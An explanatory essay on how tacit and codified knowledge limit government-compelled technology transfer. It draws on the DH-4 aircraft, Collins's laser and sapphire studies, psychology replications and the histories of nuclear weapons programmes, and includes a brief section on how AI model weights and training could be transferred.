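# Tacit versus codified knowledge as a limit on compelled technology transfer

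## Tacit knowledge, written knowledge and forced transfer

Compelled technology transfer happens when a state orders the holder of a technology to pass it on, without the holder's consent. Governments have done this by licensing patents to rivals, opening company files and seizing machinery. What the recipient gains depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge people use in their work that nobody has put, or can put, into words, diagrams or code. Codified knowledge is recorded, so anyone can store, copy and send it without the person who has it. The distinction grew out of the study of laboratories and workshops. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because a government that ordered an AI company to hand over its technology would have to decide what to ask for.

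### The 1917 patent pool and the DH-4

The Wright brothers had patented a way of controlling an aeroplane's roll by twisting its wings, and American courts had generally read the patent broadly. In December 1916 the Wright-Martin company, which had bought the patent, demanded that other manufacturers pay it five per cent of every aircraft sale, with a minimum of $10,000 a year each, according to a history of the government's aeronautics committee published by NASA (2024). The demand covered aircraft that used hinged wing flaps instead of twisting wings, as all aircraft did by then. With war approaching, one committee member proposed a compulsory licence. Congress instead voted $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents by purchase or condemnation (a forced taking with compensation).

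Wright-Martin resisted and then settled for less. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, attributes this to the threat of government action. The manufacturers' association that ran the resulting patent pool was formed on 24 July 1917 (*Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*). Each member licensed its aeroplane patents to all the others. The pool began with 130 patents on aircraft structures and excluded engines and instruments. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to its rival Curtiss and $25 to the association.

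Historians disagree about how much the pool was needed. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents had never blocked manufacturers in a market where the government was the main buyer. In a 2014 post on the Oxford University Press blog, they wrote that the government had forced patent holders into the pool at a royalty of about one per cent. If they are right, the pool solved a smaller problem than officials claimed and looks even more like a compelled transfer.

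Either way, the pool conveyed only permission. A firm could hold all 130 licences and still lack a modern warplane to build. The United States turned to the British DH-4, a two-seat observation and bombing aircraft, and MacWilliam (1997), in *The Development and Emergence of the American De Havilland (DH-4) Aeroplane*, describes the work this required. A sample aircraft reached the United States on 18 July 1917. The Dayton-Wright company took it apart, photographed it and made drawings at every step. The drawings covered thousands of components, including 2,608 wooden parts and 1,665 sheet-metal ones. Three British specialists came with the sample: a shop superintendent from its manufacturer, Airco, and one expert each in maintenance and quality control. Dayton-Wright built its first DH-4 almost entirely by hand and flew it on 29 October, just over a hundred days after the sample arrived.

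That first aircraft was not a suitable pattern for the rest, and Dayton-Wright made its thirtieth aircraft the production standard. British factories worked to "fits", which meant that a skilled worker adjusted each part until it matched its neighbour. American factories worked to "tolerances", where the drawing states how far a part may stray from its nominal size, so that parts within the limit are interchangeable. As MacWilliam notes, tolerances require less of the worker and much more of the drawings, jigs and tools. Redrawing the DH-4 for Ohio therefore meant putting into drawings and tooling some of what British workers had supplied by skill.

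Britain supplied the sample and the specialists willingly, as an ally. The US government had pressured only American patent holders, and it got from them the part of the technology that they could transfer by signing a document.

### Never writable, not yet written, kept secret

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". His purpose was partly political. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared state control of science and thought tacit knowledge too personal for any state to possess, a belief that compelled transfer directly tests.

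The claim that tacit knowledge limits forced transfer is too strong as a general rule, because what counts as tacit changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine, so a laboratory today needs only someone trained to use it.

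The sociologist Harry Collins's working definition of tacit knowledge is broader than Polanyi's phrase. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He divides it into five kinds, but a coarser division into three is enough for anyone drafting an order, as long as they keep the three distinct.

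Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. Collins gives the example of speech. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and they learn to do so by living among speakers. Reductionists expect physics and chemistry to explain all such skills one day, while others hold that abilities such as language are irreducibly social. Collins points out that this dispute makes little difference in practice, because new experiments always go through a period when nobody fully understands them. During that period, an order to produce documents won't transfer the skill. The recipient's staff need to work beside the holder's long enough to pick it up, or use a machine that makes the skill unnecessary.

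Far more knowledge is unwritten because nobody had a reason to write it down. A team that has worked together for years does not record what everyone in the room already knows, and it may not realise that a habit matters until a newcomer leaves it out and the process fails. The remedy is to pay to have this knowledge recorded, through interviews, observation, trial runs by outsiders, and new drawings like those Dayton-Wright made. An order will miss it unless it requires new records, and even then those records can capture only what the people who hold the knowledge notice they do.

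A company that keeps a secret formula in a locked file has already codified it, and the obstacle to transfer is the company's interest in keeping it secret. The right tool is a disclosure order backed by penalties and inspection, together with rules on who may see the result. Collins includes deliberate concealment in his broad sense of tacit knowledge, since a laboratory visit can reveal a trick that its owner preferred not to publish. But legal force can overcome concealment in a way that it cannot overcome the other two.

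The three are easy to confuse because in each case an outsider sees only that the recipient followed the documents and the technology does not work. An official who mistakes an unwritten method for a secret will threaten a company with fines for withholding a file that does not exist. The opposite mistake is just as harmful because it lets a company keep a secret by claiming that its methods are a matter of feel.

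"Know-how" is the wider term for all the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work, whether tacit or codified, secret or open. Lawyers have long treated it as separate from patents. In a suit over a licence that the US government took during the Second World War, Judge Madden described the plaintiff as owning both patent rights and the scientific and engineering "know-how" needed to use them in practice.

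### Five carriers, and the orders that reach them

Technology travels from holder to recipient by five carriers. A different kind of order reaches each, and each order leaves something behind.

| Carrier | What it conveys | Order that can reach it | What may stay with the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The legal right to use an invention | Compulsory licence, or transfer of the patent itself | Everything the patent does not describe |
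| Documents | Whatever someone wrote, drew or coded | Disclosure order | Unwritten practice, and the sense of which pages matter |
| Artefacts | A working machine, sample or file | Seizure | How to make, repair or improve it |
| People | Skill and judgement | Hiring, with an order to lift any contract terms that forbid it | What colleagues knew |
| Continuing help | Answers to problems as they come up | Order to assist | Effort and candour |

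The orders get weaker towards the bottom of the table. A court can transfer a patent quickly. In *United States and Alien Property Custodian v. Bendix Aviation Corporation* (1946), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey approved a decree that transferred title to about 136 patents from an aircraft-instrument maker to a federal office. Completing the transfer did not require any engineer to explain anything. Documents and machines take more effort to find and move, but an inspector can check whether they arrived.

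People are harder to compel. A government can offer an engineer a job and set aside a contract that bars her from taking it, but in peacetime a liberal state does not normally conscript her, and it cannot make her think well once she is there. Yet the success of a transfer often depends on people. In the 1930s the builders of cyclotrons, the first large particle accelerators, had plenty of published papers from the Berkeley group that invented the machine. Dennis reports that they often could not build one without access to someone who had trained there. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his own cyclotron in Washington succeeded.

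Continuing help differs from hiring because the holder's organisation stays intact and answers questions as they arise. An order to assist can require a company to keep answering. A president might try to base such an order on the Defense Production Act, the main US statute for directing private industry in the national defence. However, the recipient needs its own expertise to judge whether the answers are any good.

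### What the recipient brings

This expertise is called absorptive capacity, which the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in 1990 as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that it rests mostly on related knowledge the firm already has, and that firms build it partly as a by-product of their own research. The same blueprints are therefore more useful to some recipients than to others, and a gap that seems to come from the technology may actually come from what the recipient lacks.

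American aircraft makers had little experience to build on in 1917. According to NASA's history, the US Army ordered 59 aeroplanes in the eight years before 1916, then ordered 366 in 1916 and received 64. Engine production went better. The car industry already knew how to make engines in quantity, and firms such as Packard, Lincoln and Ford had built 20,478 of the new Liberty aircraft engines by the end of production, according to MacWilliam. Engines and airframes pose different problems, so the comparison proves nothing by itself, but the pattern is what Cohen and Levinthal would predict.

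### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The computer cuts text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers many times, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A large model has many billions of weights, stored in files that can be copied like any other file. Anyone with the weights, the right hardware and the fairly short program that performs the calculation can run the model.

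Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of finding good values for a model's weights, which start out random. The training program takes passages from a very large body of data and has the model predict each next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the actual next token, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls towards zero. The program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

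The later stages, called post-training, turn that raw model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good responses. They also have it attempt tasks, score the attempts using human ratings or automatic checks (such as whether a program it wrote runs), and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is an assistant, or an agent that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

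Model weights are an artefact that can be copied at almost no cost while the holder keeps the original. Dayton-Wright could take an aircraft apart and draw every piece, but an engineer who inspects billions of weights learns little about the data and decisions that produced them. Training code and experiment logs are documents, and so is the data recipe (the choice, filtering, mixing and ordering of the training data), to the extent that anyone recorded it. The team may never have written down why it chose one mixture and abandoned another.

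### Measuring the loss

Missing know-how rarely stops a capable recipient, but Dennis concludes that it makes weapons programmes fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The loss from an imperfect transfer is therefore best measured in time, money and quality, by comparing the recipient's results both with the holder's and with what the recipient would have achieved starting from nothing.

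To measure the transfer in time, let *H* be how long the holder would need to do the job again, *N* how long the recipient would need from nothing, and *R* how long it needs with whatever the order delivered. The order has then conveyed a share (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − *H*) of the holder's head start. If the holder needs one year, a newcomer five and the recipient two, the share is three quarters. The recipient still takes twice as long as the holder, so giving only one of these figures would mislead. The same formula applies to costs in money. Quality needs a scale suited to the product, such as the share of working chips from a production line or a model's score on a test.

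*N* is nearly always an estimate, because the recipient did not start from nothing. *R* is also hard to measure, as the DH-4 shows. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4* calls it the only US-built aircraft to see combat in the war, and dates its first combat mission to early August 1918, more than a year after the sample arrived. The Americans spent some of that year learning to build the aircraft. They spent several months on changes they had chosen to make, chiefly fitting two American machine guns, which caused trouble with cartridge ejection and with the gear that timed the shots to miss the propeller. The months spent on redesign are not evidence of what British fitters knew, but MacWilliam's account does not separate them from the time spent learning to build the aircraft.

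## Building a laser from published papers

Around 1970, several British laboratories tried to copy a small Canadian laser. Their attempts are a cleaner measure of missing know-how than the DH-4, because each laboratory could see at once whether its copy worked. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the successful laboratories had learned to build the laser.

### Seven laboratories and one device

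A gas laser makes its beam by passing an electric current through a gas. Higher gas pressure allows a more powerful beam. But above a few torr (less than a hundredth of atmospheric pressure), the current tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas, as the laser requires. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", prevented arcs at full atmospheric pressure by using pulses of current too short for them to form. Its researchers also sent the current across the beam's path instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The device became known as the TEA laser, for Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure.

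Someone who had already built the simpler "pin-bar" laser could make another in a few days. The later "double discharge" version, which used a small preliminary discharge to prepare the gas, could take several weeks because of the machining. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have.

Origin announced the laser early in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. Eighteen months later Collins went looking for British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked at each laboratory for the names of others and found seven: a government defence laboratory he calls "Grimbledon", one other government laboratory and five university departments. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications for research grants and searched for papers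 that cited the original articles. He found three laboratories through the questionnaire, four through the grant applications and one through the citations, all already on his list. He interviewed members of all seven in depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

Success meant building a laser that worked. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins recalled that a working TEA laser made whatever it pointed at smoke or burst into flames.

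### What the papers left out

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, whether published articles, preprints or internal reports. Several attempts had failed. One British group, which entered the field too late to be in his sample, built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, and the group gave up because it could not explain why.

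Apart from Origin, every laboratory with a working laser had learned from another that already had one. Collins mapped twelve links between teacher and learner. In four, someone moved for a long period, such as on a visiting fellowship or student placement. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls, often repeated because the first attempt after a visit often failed. The teacher needed to have built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

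Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and five more out of direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. Only one link began with a letter to strangers, and it seemed likely to break until students went to work at the source laboratory. A compelled transfer would usually also begin without an existing relationship.

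The electrodes, the metal parts that carry current into the gas, show how a document can mislead a careful reader. For one double discharge laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape, a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that machinists had to follow it very closely. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had succeeded completely with shapes filed roughly using templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that collaboration could have avoided a loss of perhaps six months and £2,000. The equipment for a whole laser might cost that much, and six months was several times as long as an experienced builder needed to make one.

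The defeated laboratory did not know that a rough shape would do, a fact that fits in one sentence. The source laboratory apparently did not know it either, but other recipients did because they had tried something cruder. A government with several recipients could therefore gain a good deal by making them share what they had learned. The British universities did not do this on their own. Collins told them about one another, and later deliberately passed news of one laboratory's progress to another, but no new contacts followed. Several feared that larger laboratories would take up their ideas and move faster.

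### Selective answers and paid help

Nobody reported that a visit had been refused outright, and nearly everyone said that outsiders could look round whenever they wanted. But some hosts showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which withheld whatever the visitor did not know to ask about. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this tactic only by asking detailed technical questions. A company ordered to transfer technology could do the same, and an official who checked only that it had answered every question in the order would find nothing wrong.

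Researchers also withheld information from their papers. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is always enough to prove the achievement but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Grimbledon was the most open British laboratory because, according to Collins, it was far enough ahead to have little to fear. Even so, it became harder to reach as enquiries mounted. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. Help on this scale takes up the knowledge holder's time, even when the holder is willing.

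Origin and another North American laboratory sold patent rights in some versions of the laser to two Canadian firms, and gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. Both firms went on to manufacture it. The laboratories could evidently convey the technology when they had a reason to, even though other physicists had failed to build the laser from their papers. Because the firms received the drawings and the consultancy together, the case does not show whether the drawings alone would have been enough, which is what someone drafting a disclosure order would most like to know.

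### Learning what to ignore

Bob Harrison, a scientist who had co-written a 1975 paper on laser building with Collins, already had one working TEA laser when he set out to build another. Collins followed the work and described it in his book *Changing Order*, which Thornton (2006) quotes at length in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*. Collins noticed that the new laser had thinner wires than the old one, and a graduate student agreed that this might interfere with the preliminary discharge. Harrison rightly ignored this difference and several others that Collins pointed out.

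Without that judgement, Collins wrote, they might have spent months checking. Faults in such a laser are hard to isolate because, in general, the only direct test of a part is whether it works in a complete laser, which will not work until every part does. Thornton rightly adds that a document could not list everything a builder may safely ignore, because the list is endless, but a recipient can do without the full list if it has someone to ask about the wires when they start to look suspicious.

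### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had claimed for about two decades that sapphire crystals could ring for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of such material, because a mirror that rings with a very pure tone adds less noise to the signal. They measure this property by the quality factor, or *Q*, which is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The amplitude of a crystal vibrating *f* times a second falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in *Q*/(π*f*) seconds.

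The Moscow team reported values of *Q* up to 400 million at room temperature. Collins recounts in the 2001 sapphire study that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small test crystals, the Moscow figure corresponds to a decay time of about 53 minutes and the best Western figure to less than seven. Some Western physicists doubted the claim, and others wondered whether the Russians simply had better crystals.

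In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but got no reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group still believed him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. If a holder had been compelled to share its knowledge, the recipient might well have suspected sabotage and stopped.

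Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, he and the Glasgow group measured a *Q* of more than 100 million, the first such result in the West. An American-grown crystal gave a similar figure, so the high *Q* did not depend on Russian sapphire. A member of the group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

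The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. Any friction at the thread or its clamp drains energy and lowers the reading. Checkhov used a very short loop, which made it easier to stop the thread vibrating in step with the crystal. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the Glasgow group's steel piano wire. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which cut the pumping time from two and a half hours to half that. He greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease. Above all, he would go on making tiny adjustments for days, when the Glasgow group would have accepted a result after a morning.

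The Moscow team's book, published in English in 1985, had already stated that a fatty film, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal was important. It also included a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a schematic. The book did not explain how much fat to use or that the thread was meant to be as short as drawn.

About three weeks of shared work, spread over a year, enabled the Glasgow group to exceed a limit that had stood for two decades. But contact was not essential, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

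### What disclosure can reach

The table sets out the five kinds of tacit knowledge that Collins distinguishes. Its last column applies his scheme to an order to disclose.

| Kind of knowledge | What happens | Example | Can an order to disclose reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | Laser builders who volunteered nothing | Yes, if the order covers unpublished records and lets the recipient question staff |
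| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different variables, so one does not ask and the other does not offer | The very short thread | Partly: the detail may be in the file, but the recipient has to see that it matters |
| Ostensive | People can learn it by being shown, and not from words or pictures | The right amount of grease | No, though an order to demonstrate can |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something important without knowing that it is important | A laser that worked because of its transformer's inductance, a property people then thought insignificant | No, until somebody discovers it |
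| Uncognised or uncognisable | People have an ability they cannot explain | Speaking grammatically | No: the recipient must already have it or acquire it by long immersion |

Collins found no sign of uncognisable knowledge in the sapphire case, because both groups had already learned the common language of experimental physics. Thornton's philosophical case against codification, following Wittgenstein, is that every written rule depends on an unwritten sense of how to apply it. But trained recipients share most of that sense with the holder before any order is made. The obstacles in Glasgow were more ordinary, and three weeks of personal contact removed them.

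Collins also proposes that experimenters state in their papers how hard the work was, by giving the number of months and runs the first success took and the number a typical success takes now. This would take little effort and would suit a transfer order equally well. If the Glasgow group had known that the Moscow team persisted for days, they would have had a reason to do the same. A holder can record these figures even when it cannot explain the skill behind them, and inspectors can compare them with its laboratory notebooks.

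### How a craft becomes routine

Collins describes four ways difficult procedures become routine. People who mix with one another reveal details that had been hidden or overlooked. Scientific understanding improves, so experimenters can identify and write down what they had been doing unawares. Skills that nobody can put into words spread through a community as more people learn them in person. Manufacturers can also build the procedure into a machine, as they did with the polymerase chain reaction.

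The TEA laser had begun to follow the last of these routes while Collins was studying it. One of the Canadian licensees was having some success selling the laser as a scientific instrument, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, without learning how to build one. What an order can obtain therefore depends on when it is made. The same demand for documents and machines would have yielded much more in 1975 than in 1970.

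### How much the laser study proves

Collins's sample of seven British laboratories and twelve links was small, and he did not choose it to be representative. He wrote that the field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was so new that few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills in training. In an older field, new staff would arrive with much of the tacit knowledge.

The pattern also doesn't prove that contact was necessary. Visits were easy to arrange and hosts rarely refused them, so a competent laboratory would probably have arranged one even if it didn't need to. Collins accepted that someone might build the laser from published sources, or reinvent it without them. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built a double discharge laser no more than six months after Origin, so a perfect transfer could have saved laboratories that strong at most about half a year.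 Contact was not sufficient either, since the 1974 paper reports many failures after visits. In the 2018 interview Collins instead remembered "a very clean result", in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone who had one and those whose laser didn't work had not.

Concealment is the more serious difficulty in applying the study to compelled transfer. The early articles were meant to establish priority, and some respondents thought them worse than useless as instructions. Their failure shows that laboratories had not written the method down for others, but it does not show that nobody could have. The study was not designed to distinguish between withheld knowledge and knowledge that could not be written down. Collins had been thinking of laser building as something like learning a language, and he added the term "tacit knowledge" only after a referee suggested it.

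A fairer test was under way when Collins's paper went to press. An American university laboratory was trying to build a double discharge laser from a later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, which gave scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. The laboratory's members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to have the electrodes made elsewhere, from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laser worked. The call suggests that fuller documents reduce the need for contact but do not remove it, and that a recipient with a good document can get by with a few well-chosen questions.

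Recent evidence from psychology supports this. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that aimed to repeat earlier studies as exactly as possible. Many of the researchers expected to follow a recipe, and many ended up consulting the original authors. One praised the original paper for its detail but said that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Even protocols written for use in many laboratories had to be explained by video call. A few words from a cooperative author closed most of these gaps, so the missing knowledge could have been written down but had not been.

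Some of this knowledge took practice to acquire. An assistant who had to put participants under stress learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor, who also had trainees go through the procedure as participants. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues saw such skills used in every laboratory they observed.

How much such skill affects results is harder to establish. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* draws on a large replication project in psychology whose members rated in advance how much expertise each study required. Where the rating was moderate or higher, the replications mostly found effects close to zero. Studies that needed little or no expertise showed a markedly different pattern, although the original effects had been similar in both groups. Either lost skill or errors in the original findings could explain this preliminary result. Psychologists have no test as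 clear as whether a laser sets its target on fire, so when a replication fails they often cannot tell which explanation is right.

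## Rebuilding nuclear weapons from documents

The laser builders could usually visit someone who had already built a working laser. Most states that set out to build nuclear weapons after 1945 had no such help, because the countries that had the bomb tried to stop others from getting it. But several obtained documents from an earlier programme, and they had far more money and urgency than a university physics department. Their histories give some idea of how useful documents are to a determined recipient when the holder is unwilling to help.

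*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. It concludes that if design work stopped and nobody learned from the last designers, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, also written with Spinardi, draws on the wartime work at Los Alamos (the American laboratory that designed the first bombs), interviews with later designers, and the histories of the programmes that followed.

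### Los Alamos outgrows its plan

Edward Teller recalled that fellow physicist Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. Wigner thought that once the country had produced the nuclear material, putting a bomb together would be obvious. The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

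The physicists had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943. They had mostly underestimated the engineering, which was too varied for any small group to handle. This is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it looks, because some of the growth at Los Alamos came from a decision to do more of the work on materials there. The physicists may also have lacked only knowledge that engineers and metallurgists had already written down in their own fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that this was all they lacked, but admit that historians of the project had not been asking the question.

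### What designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, asking only about unclassified matters. By then the laboratories had put a great deal of their knowledge into computer programs, typically 100,000 to a million lines long, but the designers described these programs as approximations. They checked each one against the results of past tests, and considered a prediction of a new test's explosive energy "pretty good" if it was within 25 per cent. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were done to investigate the models rather than to try out a particular weapon.

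Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a sense of which results to trust and which small changes mattered. One designer tried to record it all in a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned it by working alongside senior designers. Colleagues also reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, so some of the judgement belonged to the group rather than to any one member.

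The factories also relied on the designers' judgment. Some parts inevitably picked up nicks and scratches, and scrapping or fully testing every one would have cost too much. The factories therefore sent reports to the designers, who decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled about 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. A recipient with complete drawings could measure a scratch but, unlike Collins with Harrison's laser, would have nobody to ask whether it mattered.

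A new designer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and about ten to train fully. One interviewee said that the United States had "about fifty good designers" in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy across the two laboratories. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War, but seems to have applied the late-1980s estimate to an earlier date. On any of these counts, an order that obtained every file but missed a few dozen people would have failed to transfer much of the knowledge that designers thought essential.

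The designers had an interest in stressing the importance of judgement, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing, which was then under discussion. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were enough. A more serious limit is that all but the oldest interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons, some with little margin for error, so their experience may be a poor guide to simpler designs.

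### Programmes that started with help

MacKenzie and Spinardi give the following dates for five national programmes.

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Worked with members of an earlier team? | Set out to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
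| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the first, even though its members knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But each also had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the nuclear reaction), which usually took far more money and labour than design. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design alone would take.

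The Soviet Union had documents but nobody who had worked on the American bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying at Los Alamos, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided it was safer to copy one that worked. Even with Stalin's full support, this took them four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb project, later said that they had had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Officials questioned his first request for 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. The scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

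Khariton's account points to missing know-how, but the Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war and had to create an industry to make fissile material. Better-informed designers might have finished sooner and then had to wait for the material. The documents did save effort elsewhere because, together with the history of the American project that the US government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Comparing the Soviet four years with the American three leaves out this saving, and nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Fuchs.

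Britain also had more than twenty people, including Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos as part of a British mission before a US law ended the collaboration in 1946. Under their agreement with the Americans they left the written records behind, and some later helped to compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but between them they had not worked on every part, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to make it. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

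Some of the British delay had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. Other parts of the state were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. The team also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in Los Alamos. Those results were codified, so an order to hand over the files would have been enough to obtain them. In 1950 the project's leader changed the design for safety reasons, and the team changed it again in 1951. These changes were choices, like the American guns on the DH-4. The remaining causes were many practical problems in making the components. Some arose in areas where the veterans had felt confident, and the team solved several only in a rush during the last year.

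The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 and could draw on the US stock of fissile material, so a shortage of materials cannot explain its early failures. Staff with the right clearance could also read whatever Los Alamos had written down. Los Alamos gave some technical help, but bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard to work face to face. Only a small minority of the new staff had designed weapons before. Their first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed, and the first explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower. Their first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

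However, Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos, and its first designs used novel materials and techniques. Its failures show how little the files helped with something new, but they are poor evidence that the staff could not have reproduced an existing weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of their view.

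US officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis, relying on news reports, dates the gift to 1982 and adds that it included enough enriched uranium for two weapons. If so, a shortage of material did not delay Pakistan's first bomb. Pakistan still reportedly took several years to master the design. One US official compared the blueprints to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis concludes that the gift did little to speed up the programme. Pakistan's is the weakest of these cases because the evidence for it is press reports and officials' remarks about a secret programme.

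China itself had received grudging help from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb and then broke the promise. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapon designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts withdrew in 1960, two designers left behind shredded documents that the Chinese could still read and use.

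### What "uninvented" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for a long time, perhaps two generations, nobody alive would have the practical skills. They do not claim that humanity could forget the bomb, because they expect textbook physics to survive anything short of social catastrophe. People could still build nuclear weapons from the surviving diagrams and instructions, but they would have to reinvent part of the process.

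"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" gives three reasons not to overstate how hard it would be to rebuild the weapons after tacit knowledge was lost. People would still know that the weapons are possible, which alone encourages them to keep trying after early failures. Civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work would keep related skills alive. Past programmes may also have been more elaborate than necessary, so a state that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less after the first bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France, at eight, was slower.

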